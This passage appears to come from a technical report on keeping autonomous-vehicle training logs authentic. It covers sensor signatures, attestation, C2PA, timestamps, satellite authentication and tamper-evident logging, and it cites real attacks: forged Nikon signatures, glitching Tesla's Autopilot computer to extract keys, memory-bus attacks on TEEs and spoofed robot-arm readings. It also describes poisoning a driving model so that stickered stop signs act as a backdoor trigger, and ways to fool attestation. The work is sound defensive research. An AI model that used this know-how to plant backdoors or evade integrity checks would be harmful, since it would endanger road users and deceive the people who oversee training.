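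The development step would therefore have to move into the car. Software in a TEE would check the sensor signatures, compress the video and sign the result. The training team would then have to trust the car's computer, which Apple's design avoids, because malware that broke into the TEE could change the video after the software had checked the signatures.

Spot checks could recover some of the lost assurance. The car could upload a compressed clip but keep the signed raw frames for a while. The server would then pick one frame at random and request the raw version, which is only about a megabyte. It would verify the sensor's signature and compare the raw frame with the compressed one. If an attacker has altered a stop sign in 90 of the clip's 900 frames, one check has a 10% chance of catching it. An attacker who needs 50 such clips would get all of them through only about 0.5% of the time.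 Every signed frame must include a frame number, or the car could send a different frame from the one requested.

Signing would also have to run all the time. A phone can restart its sensor before taking a picture, but a car can't restart its cameras when the driver brakes hard, because the driving software is using them and the event of interest has already begun.

A training log combines several camera views with the car's speed, steering and braking. An attacker could pair a genuine video of a car stopping at a sign with a genuine record of the same car driving straight through a junction elsewhere, and each part might carry a valid signature. To prevent this, the vehicle must also sign all the parts together, much as the Secure Enclave ties outside facts to a photograph. This signature is still unreliable if the brake or steering data was wrong when it reached the signing chip.

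### How attestation works at a distance

If a car processes video on board, the training team has to rely on the software that does it, so the team needs attestation from the car's computer. The software hash in that attestation comes from a process called measured boot. A small program that nobody can modify runs first and hashes the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader hashes the operating system and then starts it, and the operating system does the same for the camera software. Each hash goes to a register in a security chip.

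Software can change this register only by giving the chip a new measurement *m*, and the chip then replaces the old value *r* with H(*r*, *m*). If an attacker has modified the operating system, the bootloader adds the wrong hash before the modified system runs. That system can add more measurements, but it can't restore the correct value.

The chip sends the server a signed reply, called the evidence, that includes the register value. A separate service, the verifier, can check the evidence and send the training team only a verdict, so the team doesn't have to track every chip and software release itself.

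Checking a car in the morning gives little assurance about a clip that arrives in the afternoon. The coalition behind C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how an image or video was made, describes a way to tie the check to the clip. In "explicit attestation", the device signs measurements of its software together with data from the application, such as a hash of the application's statement about a file. A car could include the hash of each clip and so prove which software was running when it signed that clip.

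Attestation still identifies software without proving how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen showed this with two test servers that processed photographs, one of which also secretly kept some data about each picture. Both programs were on the approved list. Across 27 photographs, both passed attestation and returned identical JPEGs, yet the hidden data was enough to reconstruct a small version of every photograph. Their concern was privacy, and they don't suggest that Apple does this. The same limit applies to false training data, because a car will still pass attestation if its approved software has a bug that lets an attacker change frames in memory.

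### C2PA and its assurance levels

The training team also needs a format for this evidence, such as a C2PA manifest. The manifest contains a hash of the file's content and statements about the file, including which device made it and how it was later edited. The product that creates the manifest signs it, and a viewer checks the signing certificate against a list of trusted certificate authorities. The coalition established its official trust list in January 2024 and now runs it through a conformance programme that requires certificate authorities to meet a common policy (C2PA, 2025).

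The programme has two assurance levels for products that create manifests. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the level shows how confident a viewer can be that the product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. The coalition sets each product's maximum level based on its security design, and the certificate shows the level of the particular copy, which may be lower. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide by the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible. Level 2 requires the product to keep its keys in secure hardware and to provide "dynamic security evidence", which presumably includes attestation. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

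Hardware key storage guards against thefts like the security firm ElcomSoft's extraction of signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras, but it doesn't show that the pixels came from the camera's own sensor. A device could keep its key safe and still use it to sign video from an HDMI adapter. A training team that accepts C2PA files would need to know both which level the device reached and how it authenticates its sensor.

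Apple criticises C2PA on similar grounds, because products attach the record after capture and an attacker could compromise any later step. Many products do work this way, but the C2PA format doesn't require it. For example, Jang's design writes evidence of a protected capture into an ordinary C2PA manifest.

A carmaker that collects data only from its own vehicles could manage without C2PA, because it already controls the certificates and the software at both ends. C2PA would be more useful for recordings from outside suppliers, or for clips the carmaker may later have to show to a regulator or court.

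### Proving the time

Whoever controls a car's computer can change its clock, so a signed timestamp from that computer is weak evidence of when a recording was made. Apple Reference Image instead gives each photograph an earliest and a latest possible time.

To establish the earliest possible time for a photograph, the phone regularly requests a token, a signed statement of the current time, from Apple's timestamp service. It includes the newest token in the photograph's signed data. Nobody can predict the service's signature, so a photograph that includes the 14:00 token can't have been finished before 14:00. To establish the latest possible time, the phone requests a second token after the capture. Usually, a device sends the service a hash of the file, and the service signs the hash together with the time. The file must have existed by then, because nobody could have calculated its hash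 otherwise.

Phones receive a new token every 15 minutes on average, and less often with a poor connection. Suppose a car does the same. It receives a token at 14:00, records a clip at 14:09 and receives the next one at 14:12, so the window for the recording time is 12 minutes. If it loses its connection at 14:00 and regains it at 17:00, the window is three hours. Rechsteiner reports that when Apple can't verify the first token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest date, because the feature didn't exist before then.

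A 12-minute window is narrow enough to expose last year's footage presented as new, but too wide to show that two cars passed the same sign within seconds of each other, which would help in comparing their recordings. A carmaker could narrow the window by requesting tokens every minute while the car is connected. Between tokens, signed frame numbers show the order of events but not their exact times.

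The time bounds apply to the signature, and the capture may be older. If the sensor signs immediately, the difference is negligible. If a TEE signs later, malware might give it old frames and get a fresh timestamp for them. The TEE itself has to check the link's MACs and frame numbers to confirm that the frames came from the current session.

### Proving the place

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civilian signals traditionally carried no authentication, so a nearby transmitter could imitate them and make a car record the wrong location. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, now offers a defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

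OSNMA uses MACs but releases the key after a delay, so it doesn't need a secret shared with millions of receivers. A satellite first broadcasts data about its orbit and clock together with a MAC. About 30 seconds later, it broadcasts the key, which the receiver uses to verify the data it stored. An attacker who learns the key from this broadcast can't use it to forge data, because the receiver no longer accepts new data under that key. This works only if the receiver's own clock is roughly right.

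The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators calculate a chain of keys by hashing each key to get the next, then release them in reverse order. A receiver can check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the key released before it, but it can't work out the next key in advance. A digital signature protects the first key released.

OSNMA authenticates the content of Galileo's navigation messages, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them quickly enough for the receiver to accept them. If the delay is the same for every satellite, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. Delaying satellites by different amounts can produce other false positions, since each microsecond adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance to a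 satellite. OSNMA also covers only Galileo, so a receiver that also uses unauthenticated signals from other systems may still accept forged ones.

Satellite messages are public, and anyone can make a matching MAC once the key is released, so a copy of the messages in a training log doesn't prove to a distant team that the car received them at the stated place. The team has to rely on a signed report from the receiver, or from attested software connected to it. Vronicle includes an optional location field, but its prototype doesn't fill it in. Jang proposes sending the location from trusted hardware straight to the TEE. The carmaker can also compare the reported route with wheel speed, motion sensors and landmarks in the video, so an owner faking a location would have to make all of these agree.

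### What the team can believe after a successful check

Suppose a clip comes with sensor signatures that attested software has checked, two time tokens and a signed position, and everything verifies. The training team can then believe the following sentence:

"If the keys are still secret and the approved hardware and software worked as intended, certified camera 4711 produced the pixels used to make this clip between 14:00 and 14:12, the car's satellite receiver calculated this position during that time, and nobody has altered the clip since the car signed it."

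## How is a log kept complete and unaltered between the vehicle and the data centre?

The training team cannot tell from a valid signature on one clip whether other clips are missing. A car may hold recordings for hours before uploading them, during which malware or a dishonest owner can delete some. For example, an attacker who wants the fleet to ignore stop signs with stickers on them might delete every clip in which the car stopped at one. Tamper-evident logging is meant to make deletions and later edits detectable.

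### Chains and disposable keys

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The car hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous entry's hash. A change to entry 5 of 100 therefore changes hashes 5 through 100.

In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) used a chain like this to record what a robot believed about the objects around it. On data from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, the chain exposed all 412 corruptions that Li planted and added 1.72% to storage. A real attacker who edited entry 5 would also recalculate every hash after it. Li acknowledges that detecting a complete replacement requires an additional safeguard, such as a signature or a final hash kept elsewhere.

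Adding a MAC to each entry helps until an attacker breaks into the machine and finds the key. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* addresses this by using each key for only one entry. The machine and a trusted server share a starting key. After each entry, the machine replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. The keys are long and random, so an attacker who finds the current key can't work backwards to the earlier ones.

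An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds only key 101. They can forge entries from then on but can't make a valid MAC for an altered entry 5. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The server still has the starting key, so it can calculate the other keys and check the whole log. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining forward security for logs. Schneier and Kelsey's journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), describes their method as requiring little computation.

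Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a break-in the machine writes whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. The first limit is serious for fleets, because an owner who plans to poison the training data can take over the car before it records anything, and every false entry will then be correctly chained. Forward security is more useful when the break-in comes later, since the team can keep the recordings made before it, provided it can work out when the break-in happened.

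### Cutting off the end

An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 can delete entries 91 to 100, and the remaining 90 entries will still form a valid chain with valid MACs. This is a truncation attack. Ma and Tsudik point out that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme doesn't detect it if the server has no record of how many entries to expect.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme includes a closing entry. The attacker can't forge one at position 91, because key 91 no longer exists, so nobody can shorten a properly closed log unnoticed. But a car that loses power never writes a closing entry, so an attacker can shorten the log and make it look like a power loss. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) report in *HARDLOG* that ordinary system crashes also set off false tampering alarms, and that administrators struggle to distinguish crashes from tampering.

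Another approach is to keep one running tag for the whole log. The machine combines each new entry's MAC with the tag and overwrites the old value. To cut the log back to entry 90, the attacker would need the tag from that point, which no longer exists. Ma and Tsudik proposed MAC and signature versions of this approach. The signature versions need caution, because *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that a later researcher found attacks that recover the secret key in two variants.

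A single tag can show that a log was changed, but not where. Saving intermediate tags narrows down the location, but *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) shows that saving them unencrypted makes the truncation attack possible again, because the attacker can restore an old tag and delete everything after it. The paper's system, Nitro, saves a tag only occasionally and encrypts it first.

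An easier way for a car to expose entries deleted from the end of a log is to write entries at a fixed rate. Ma and Tsudik note that this would let a server notice missing entries. They consider it wasteful for logs of irregular events, but cameras already run at a fixed rate. If a car writes one numbered "heartbeat" entry per second, even when nothing interesting happens, half an hour of driving should produce 1,800 entries, and a log with 1,700 needs an explanation. A hardware counter that only goes up gives a second check, because an attacker who deletes entries can't turn the counter back.

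The car can also send the carmaker a checkpoint every minute, containing its latest entry number and hash. This limits undetected deletion to entries recorded since the last checkpoint. With a good connection, that is at most a minute of data. On a three-hour drive without coverage, it could be the whole drive, so the counter and heartbeats still matter.

At one entry per second, storage is hardly an obstacle for a vehicle. Ma and Tsudik worry about the storage overhead of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme in medical implants, but they put it at 64 bytes per entry, which comes to about 230 kilobytes an hour.

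### One signature for 240 frames

A car with eight 8-megapixel cameras, each recording 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second, produces 240 frames every second, or about 23 gigabits (2.88 gigabytes) of raw data. Each camera produces 360 megabytes a second, nine times the upper figure that Alhabib and Yadav give for cameras. Their figure is presumably for lower-resolution cameras or compressed video.

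The car could chain all 240 frames and sign the last hash. To check one early frame, though, the training team would need the hashes of nearly all the others. A hash tree makes this much cheaper:

1. The car hashes each frame and adds 16 fixed filler values, which gives 256 hashes.
2. It hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, which leaves 128. It repeats this to get 64, 32 and so on, until after eight rounds there is a single hash, the root.
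3. It signs the root together with the number of the second and the previous root, so that the seconds form a chain.

To prove that one frame belongs to that second, the car sends the frame and the neighbouring hash from each of the eight rounds. The eight hashes total 256 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The team hashes the frame, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, and repeats this with each of the others in order. It then compares the final result with the signed root.

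The proof also fixes the frame's position, because each neighbour goes either on the left or on the right. If the car numbers everything from zero and places the eight cameras' simultaneous frames side by side, position 100 is always frame 12 from camera 4, so an attacker can't pass off a frame from another camera or moment as that one.

Signing one root instead of 240 frames greatly reduces signing time on a small processor. Shepherd and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds for an ECDSA signature on a 1.2 GHz ARM board. At that speed, signing every frame would take 4.8 seconds for each second of driving, while signing only the root would take 2% of that second.

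The hashing takes more computation. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, with 64 rounds per block, so a circuit that performs one round per clock cycle handles about one byte per cycle. One such circuit per camera would need to run at a little over 360 MHz, which is easy for a modern chip. In software, a processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash very roughly one to two gigabytes a second. Eight cameras would therefore occupy two or three cores, which the carmaker would probably prefer to use for driving.

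The car also has to discard raw video almost immediately, because an hour of it from these cameras would fill more than 10 terabytes. The root can therefore be used to spot-check raw frames only while they remain in a short buffer. For later checks, the car needs a second hash tree built from the compressed video. If each camera produces 5 megabytes per half minute, all eight produce less than 5 gigabytes an hour, which a car can store for days and hash without special circuits.

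A hash tree can also cover a whole log as it grows. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a design in which the machine that keeps the log must prove to auditors that a given entry is still there and that the current log agrees with the version they saw earlier. The proofs grow with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a million entries needs proofs of about 20 hashes. The paper reports speeds of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second.

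*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) presents a hash tree for large numbers of devices that connect only now and then. Each device sends the hash and timestamp of every log entry to a trusted "log notary", which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. After each hour, the notary builds a tree in which each entry's position depends on its timestamp. It publishes the root, keeps about 8 kilobytes of summary data and discards the rest. If someone later alters the device's log, the recalculated root won't match, and the summary data can locate the altered entry to within a fraction of a second.

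One server handled around 700,000 entries a second, enough for 700,000 cars driving at the same time if each sent one root per second. A million cars driving for an hour a day would add about 8 gigabytes of summary data daily, which is tiny compared with the video.

### Getting entries out of an attacker's reach

All these schemes leave a short window for tampering between an event and the moment the logger protects its entry. Special hardware can shorten this window or protect the keys, and several research groups have measured the overhead.

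EmLog, a system by Shepherd and colleagues, logs inside a TEE on a small ARM board. It handled 430 to 625 entries a second and used about five times as much storage as plain logs. That rate would be just about enough for one entry for each of the 240 frames. EmLog runs faster if it collects more entries in memory before saving them, but a power cut then destroys more of the log.

HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, sends log entries over USB to a separate device that only allows additions, so malware on the main computer can't delete them. Before a risky operation, such as starting a new program, the computer waits until the device has stored all earlier entries. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Ordinary programs ran 6.3% slower on average with HardLog.

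The device took 56.5 milliseconds to store 10 megabytes, or about 177 megabytes a second. That is half the output of one raw camera in the example, but ample for roots and compressed video. HardLog is poorly suited to a car in two ways. If the device fills up, the computer pauses any program that needs to log something, which would be dangerous in driving software. The design also does not address physical attacks, and a car's owner can unplug components.

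Ahmad and colleagues consider 15 milliseconds safe because the log-deleting attacks they looked at needed hundreds. In *Sealing the Window*, however, Mishra and Sekar tried exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all finished within 15 milliseconds. Their system, WinSeal, needs no special hardware and sends entries to a remote server, usually within 5 milliseconds and always within 10. It slowed demanding test programs by 9.5%, or 15% with MACs on every entry. Without a connection, entries pile up on the machine, so Mishra and Sekar recommend the MACs for devices that are often offline, which would include most cars at least some of the time.

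Loggers can also lose entries without any attack. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, dropped between 31% and 98% of its entries, while Nitro dropped at most 2.2%. Nitro gives each processor core its own key and tag so the cores don't have to wait for each other. These tests recorded very large numbers of operating-system events, and a log with one root per second would be far less demanding.

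In many schemes, a single gap left by lost entries makes everything after it impossible to verify. WinSeal derives each key from the entry's sequence number, so later entries can still be verified. The gap remains visible, and the carmaker has to decide how many gaps to accept before it stops using a car's recordings.

There is less evidence from robots. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting SealFS, a file system that protects logs with a long random key. A hardware module uses a piece of the key for each entry, then overwrites that piece, while a copy of the full key is kept somewhere safe for checking the log. If each piece were 32 bytes, a gigabyte of key would last more than 8,000 hours if the robot sealed one root per second, but only about 36 hours if it sealed each of the 240 frames per second separately. Abela and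 colleagues had not finished the robot version and give no throughput for it.

### When most of the log stays in the car

Fleets upload only a small part of what they record. From an hour of driving, the carmaker may want a single 30-second clip. If the car sends the hour's 3,600 roots as it drives, it commits to the whole hour of video without uploading any of it.

Suppose the car later uploads a clip that starts at 14:09:10. The training team checks the clip's frames against the 30 roots it received from the car at the time. If they match, the clip belongs at that point in that car's log, and nobody has edited it since the car sent the roots. If an attacker digitally adds stickers to stored clips that evening, those clips will fail the check.

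The team can also request footage from around the clip, such as the minute before it or the views from the other seven cameras, and check that against the roots too. If the clip shows the car passing a stickered stop sign, the sign should appear in the distance a few seconds earlier and then in a side camera's view afterwards. Someone who feeds false pixels into one camera cable would have to fake all of this footage consistently, before knowing which parts the team will request. Forgery is still possible for someone who has extracted the car's signing key or whose malware can alter the frames before they are hashed.

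None of this shows that the uploaded clips were selected fairly. If a car passes a stop sign with stickers on it 20 times, stops 19 times and drives through once, malware could upload only the clip in which it drove through. That clip is genuine, it matches its roots, and its surroundings look normal. The carmaker also has roots for the other 19 passes, but they are hashes, and nobody can tell from a hash that the picture contained a stop sign.

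Logging each time the trigger fires would help a little, because a clip deleted afterwards would leave an entry with no video. But malware that controls the trigger can stop it from firing, so no entry is made.

Random audits are stronger. After the roots arrive, the carmaker picks some seconds at random and requests the video for them. If the car has destroyed 1% of its recording, 100 requests have a 63% chance of hitting a gap, and 300 have a 95% chance. The random clips also give the team a fair sample to compare with the clips selected by the trigger. If the car usually stops at stop signs with stickers on them in the sample but never does in the uploads, something is wrong. However, such signs may be so rare that the sample contains none.

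Audits conflict with privacy because auditors request data from ordinary driving that the owner may not want to share. Some gaps in a log are legitimate, such as the minutes that Rivian's vehicles discard around an owner's saved places. A log can keep the hashes of discarded frames and record the reason, so that a legitimate deletion doesn't look like tampering. But the owner chooses the saved places, and a dishonest owner could use them to hide footage near the start or end of a drive.

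### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a hash chain that several parties hold copies of, with a rule for agreeing on each new block. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) applies the idea to crashes. The cars in an accident request nearby vehicles' records of it. Other vehicles in the same mobile phone cell, chosen partly by reputation, check these records against their hashes. If enough of them agree, say three out of four, one of them creates a new block and sends it to the vehicle licensing authority.

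The checking vehicles weren't at the scene, so they can confirm only that the data arrived intact. The nearby witnesses are more valuable. If a car reports 20 miles an hour and three others measured a higher speed, an investigator has good reason to doubt the car's report. But the carmaker could collect witness reports on an ordinary server. When no other vehicle is around, Guo and colleagues fall back on the car's own event data recorder, a type of crash recorder that some laws require. They had not yet tested the system in practice.

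*AuthROS* (2022) uses the public blockchain Ethereum to let authorised robots share important data. Koisser and Sadeghi doubt that blockchains suit large-scale logging. They say that public blockchains are slow and expensive, and that private ones multiply the storage and network traffic of a normal logging service. A car that produces 23 gigabits of data a second could put only hashes on a blockchain, and the video would have to be stored elsewhere.

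If a carmaker only signs its own checkpoints, it could sign two conflicting ones for the same minute and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. A shared ledger prevents this because everyone sees the same history, and the carmaker can't quietly replace it. This matters in a dispute over a crash, where the carmaker may have something to hide. It matters less for poisoning, where the carmaker is the victim and wants accurate data, although a ledger would make it harder for an insider to swap old files. A ledger doesn't protect against false frames that entered the log before the car hashed them.

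Sending a copy of each checkpoint to one or two outside organisations would give most of the same protection at much lower cost. Schneier and Kelsey suggested an even simpler version, in which each machine records other machines' latest hashes in its own log. Cars that share a depot could do this overnight, and anyone rewriting one car's history would then have to rewrite the other cars' logs too.

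## How can a valid signature end up on data that no sensor recorded?

A signed clip is trustworthy only if the signing keys remain secret and the approved hardware and software work as intended. Researchers have shown that both conditions can fail in commercially available cameras, cars and server processors. Some attacks fed false data to a signer that was working correctly, while others obtained the key or broke into the isolated processor that held it. The rules for checking signatures can also have gaps, and signature algorithms can become easier to break over time.

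### Cameras and robots that sign false input

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs in the C2PA format. About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one, to combine a black frame from the Z6 III with an image from a second camera that had no signing function. The Z6 III signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the signed image.

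Horshack later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. His main equipment was two cameras of the same model, and he did not steal a key or break any cryptography. The signing code worked correctly, but the picture should not have reached it.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued for it, so honest photographers also lost the proof of origin for their pictures. This did not stop the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera kept its certificate, and could go on signing, until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud. Verification sites had code to check for revoked certificates but didn't run it by default. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that months after the revocation, Adobe's checking tool still reported a forged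 picture as valid. A second tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* judged that the damage was probably minor because few people used the system yet. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* reported that the service was still off.

A car could have a similar weakness in any function that feeds stored images into the software ahead of the signer. For example, engineers may replay old recordings through a car's computer to test a new driving model. If the signer can't distinguish a replay from live video, it will sign whatever somebody loads. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon either refuse unsigned pictures in multiple-exposure mode or stop signing multiple exposures. A carmaker could likewise switch off the signer during replays.

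Robots have the same problem with readings from their joints. Many of them run Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a software framework that passes messages between a robot's parts. Its security extension, SROS 2, authenticates and encrypts messages, but only after they enter the protected communication software. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack before that point. They assumed the victim had installed a malicious third-party software package, which ran with ordinary user permissions and had no access to the security keys. The package replaced a robot arm's readings with those of a simulated arm. SROS 2 then authenticated the false readings and delivered them as genuine.

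The real arm followed the attacker's commands while the operator's screen showed it doing its assigned job. The attack worked in all 100 runs with SROS 2 and all 100 without it. The false readings added less than 3 milliseconds of delay, and no messages went missing.

The researchers also built four detectors that look for implausible readings. Raw simulator output got past one of them 97% of the time, but past the other three only 5% to 13%. After the researchers made the simulated motion more lifelike, 87% to 100% of the attacks got past each detector. If the detectors' errors are independent, about 81% would get past all four. The researchers forged only still images of the finished task, not video, and they consider it impractical for an attacker to forge several live camera streams at once.

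Forged readings could enter a robot's training log with valid authentication if the log stores the messages that ROS 2 delivers. Shen and colleagues propose adding a secure chip at the sensor to sign each reading, together with a counter, as soon as it is taken. An attacker would then have to tamper with the sensor or with the software that later processes the readings. Apple's camera sensor already does something similar for photographs. A robot arm would need many chips, though, because it has sensors in every joint and each would need its own key and certificate.

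### Extracting a car's key

In 2023 three researchers from TU Berlin took control of the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They used voltage glitching, which means briefly disturbing a chip's power supply so that it makes an error, for example while checking whether its software is genuine. Their tools cost about 600 euros, according to Računalniške novice's *Students bypass advanced protection of Tesla cars* (2023). According to the team's summary, CCC's *Back in the driver's seat*, they could extract code, user data and the unique key that the computer uses to authenticate itself to Tesla's servers.

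In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report that largely the same attack worked on Hardware 4, the next generation of Tesla's computer, and that they met no new protections against it, although they had to remove more components from the circuit board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that was roughly one success every six seconds.

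They again extracted the key that identifies the computer to Tesla. The chip's root key, from which it derives other keys, seems to have stayed safe. Kühnapfel and colleagues advise manufacturers to use key slots wherever possible. A key slot is hardware storage that lets the chip's encryption circuit use a key without exposing it to the software, so an attacker who takes over the software can't copy it.

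An attacker with a stolen identity key could presumably connect a laptop to the carmaker's servers as if it were the car. A carmaker that accepted any clip sent over an authenticated connection would then accept the attacker's clips too. The team's talks cover access to the computer and its secrets, not false training clips, and Tesla may run other checks on what its cars upload.

Glitching can also undermine attestation. If a fault lets an attacker's code run early enough in a measured boot, that code can report the hash of the official software and then start different software.

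### Attacks on the isolated processor

A TEE offers little protection against someone who can open the machine, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) show in *TEE.fail*. They placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory and captured the encrypted data passing between them. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so they could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They recovered the key behind Intel's attestation from a single signing operation.

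The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. The servers they attacked were fully up to date, and Intel's attestation system rated them as trusted. With a stolen key, the researchers could produce valid attestations for software running outside any trusted execution environment (TEE). They could also present an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

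Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD doesn't plan a fix either. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are outside the scope of the protection AMD offers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to that technology, states that users must trust whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. This is a reasonable assumption for a large data centre, but in a privately owned car the owner hosts the computer.

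The attack would not work unchanged on car computers. Tesla's Hardware 4, for instance, has its memory chips on the circuit board, where they are harder to tap than a server's plug-in modules. But many TEEs in phones and embedded computers don't encrypt their memory, so an attacker who managed to tap it could read the data directly.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, that extracted the secret seed for the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan. Someone with the seed could presumably also calculate the keys for newer firmware, so an update might not restore trust in the chip.

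Researchers have responded mainly with ways to check where a machine is and who runs it. Chuang and colleagues describe services that confirm that a processor sits in a secure data centre, or that accept only processors on a known list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it controls, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine at home as one of the organisation's. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machine when those involved have a reason to cheat.

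A carmaker can use these ideas for the servers that check and process uploads. They don't help with private cars, because owners keep those in their own garages. A robotaxi company can protect its cars more easily, because it owns them and keeps them in its own depots, and a passenger can tamper with one only during a ride.

### Owners, remote intruders and whole fleets

The owner of a car can disconnect its computer from the network, put it on a workbench and attack it for months. With that much time, an attack that works only once in 206 attempts is good enough, and an owner who destroys the computer can get another from a scrapyard. Remote intruders can't solder wires to a chip, so they need a software bug, which the carmaker can fix with an update once somebody notices it. Hardware flaws last much longer. According to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full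 Self-Driving for free*, the TU Berlin researchers said Tesla would need physical access to a car to undo one of their attacks.

Remote intruders do have one big advantage over owners because a bug that works on one car probably works on every car with the same software. An owner who extracts a key usually gets the key for only one car, unless the manufacturer has put the same key in many devices. Chuang and colleagues found such a case in Secret, a blockchain network that gave every participating machine the same master key. They broke into one machine's TEE and obtained the key that protected the whole network's confidential data. If every front camera in a fleet shared a signing key, someone who extracted it from one scrapped car could forge video from all of them.

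Giving each vehicle its own key makes large-scale forgery laborious. If Rivian's 400,000 driving sequences a day came from 50,000 vehicles, each would send an average of eight. An attacker who wanted to supply 1% of the total without any car exceeding that average would need the keys of 500 cars. If a skilled person took a day per car to remove the computer, extract its key and put the computer back, this would be more than two years' work, and the attacker would also need access to all 500 cars.

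A backdoor may need far fewer clips. One car with a stolen key could send 240 forged clips in a month at the average rate. Giving each device its own key therefore protects a fleet well against mass forgery, but much less well against a patient attacker who needs only a few hundred clips of stop signs with stickers.

*Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* describes an earlier attack by the Berlin team that could have let people clone a Tesla's internal identity. The carmaker can notice a copied key if the clone and the real car both upload, because their sequence numbers will clash or the same car will seem to be in two cities at once. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the real car offline.

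### Gaps in the rules for checking signatures

Verification software can accept a forgery even when the keys are safe. Golaszewski and colleagues carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modeling the messages mathematically and searching for attacks that the rules allow. They concluded that the specifications don't achieve even the two security goals C2PA claims, which are to reveal any change to a manifest and any change to most of the file it describes.

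C2PA's handling of revoked certificates, which let the Nikon forgeries pass, is part of the problem. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional, out of concern for privacy, and allows only one method, in which the viewer's software asks a server about a particular certificate. The server can then learn whose pictures someone is viewing. C2PA forbids the other common method, in which the software downloads a list of all revoked certificates and checks whether the certificate is on it. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the list would protect privacy better.

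The size of a revocation list is hardly a problem for a fleet. If a carmaker had revoked 10,000 out of a million certificates, and each entry took about 40 bytes, the list would take up about 400 kilobytes.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found a weakness in how C2PA records time. The camera signs the picture, and an outside service can optionally timestamp the signature. But nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it with a different one without validators detecting the change. The researchers recommend putting timestamped statements inside the signed data.

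C2PA also lets a product exclude parts of a file from protection, so that people can later remove private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the satellite-derived location unprotected. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. In a training log, the same gap would let someone change a clip's recorded location to another city.

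Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA's conformance programme misses these problems because it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. They add that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specifications incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

Most of these problems are easier to fix in a fleet than on the open internet. News readers may use different validators with different defaults, but a carmaker runs the single validator that checks its training data. The carmaker can check every certificate for revocation and reject any clip with unprotected fields. It should also accept only keys it has issued to its own cars. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that attackers can strip a C2PA manifest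 from a file and attach a new one with different statements. The new signature may be valid, but it will not come from a key the carmaker issued.

### Revoking a key without losing honest recordings

Nikon had to invalidate every certificate because the flaw had been there since the service began. When an attacker steals a single car's key, the carmaker may be able to keep the recordings from before the theft. For example, if it learns in June that someone extracted the key in mid-March, it can revoke everything the car signed from 1 March onwards and keep the rest.

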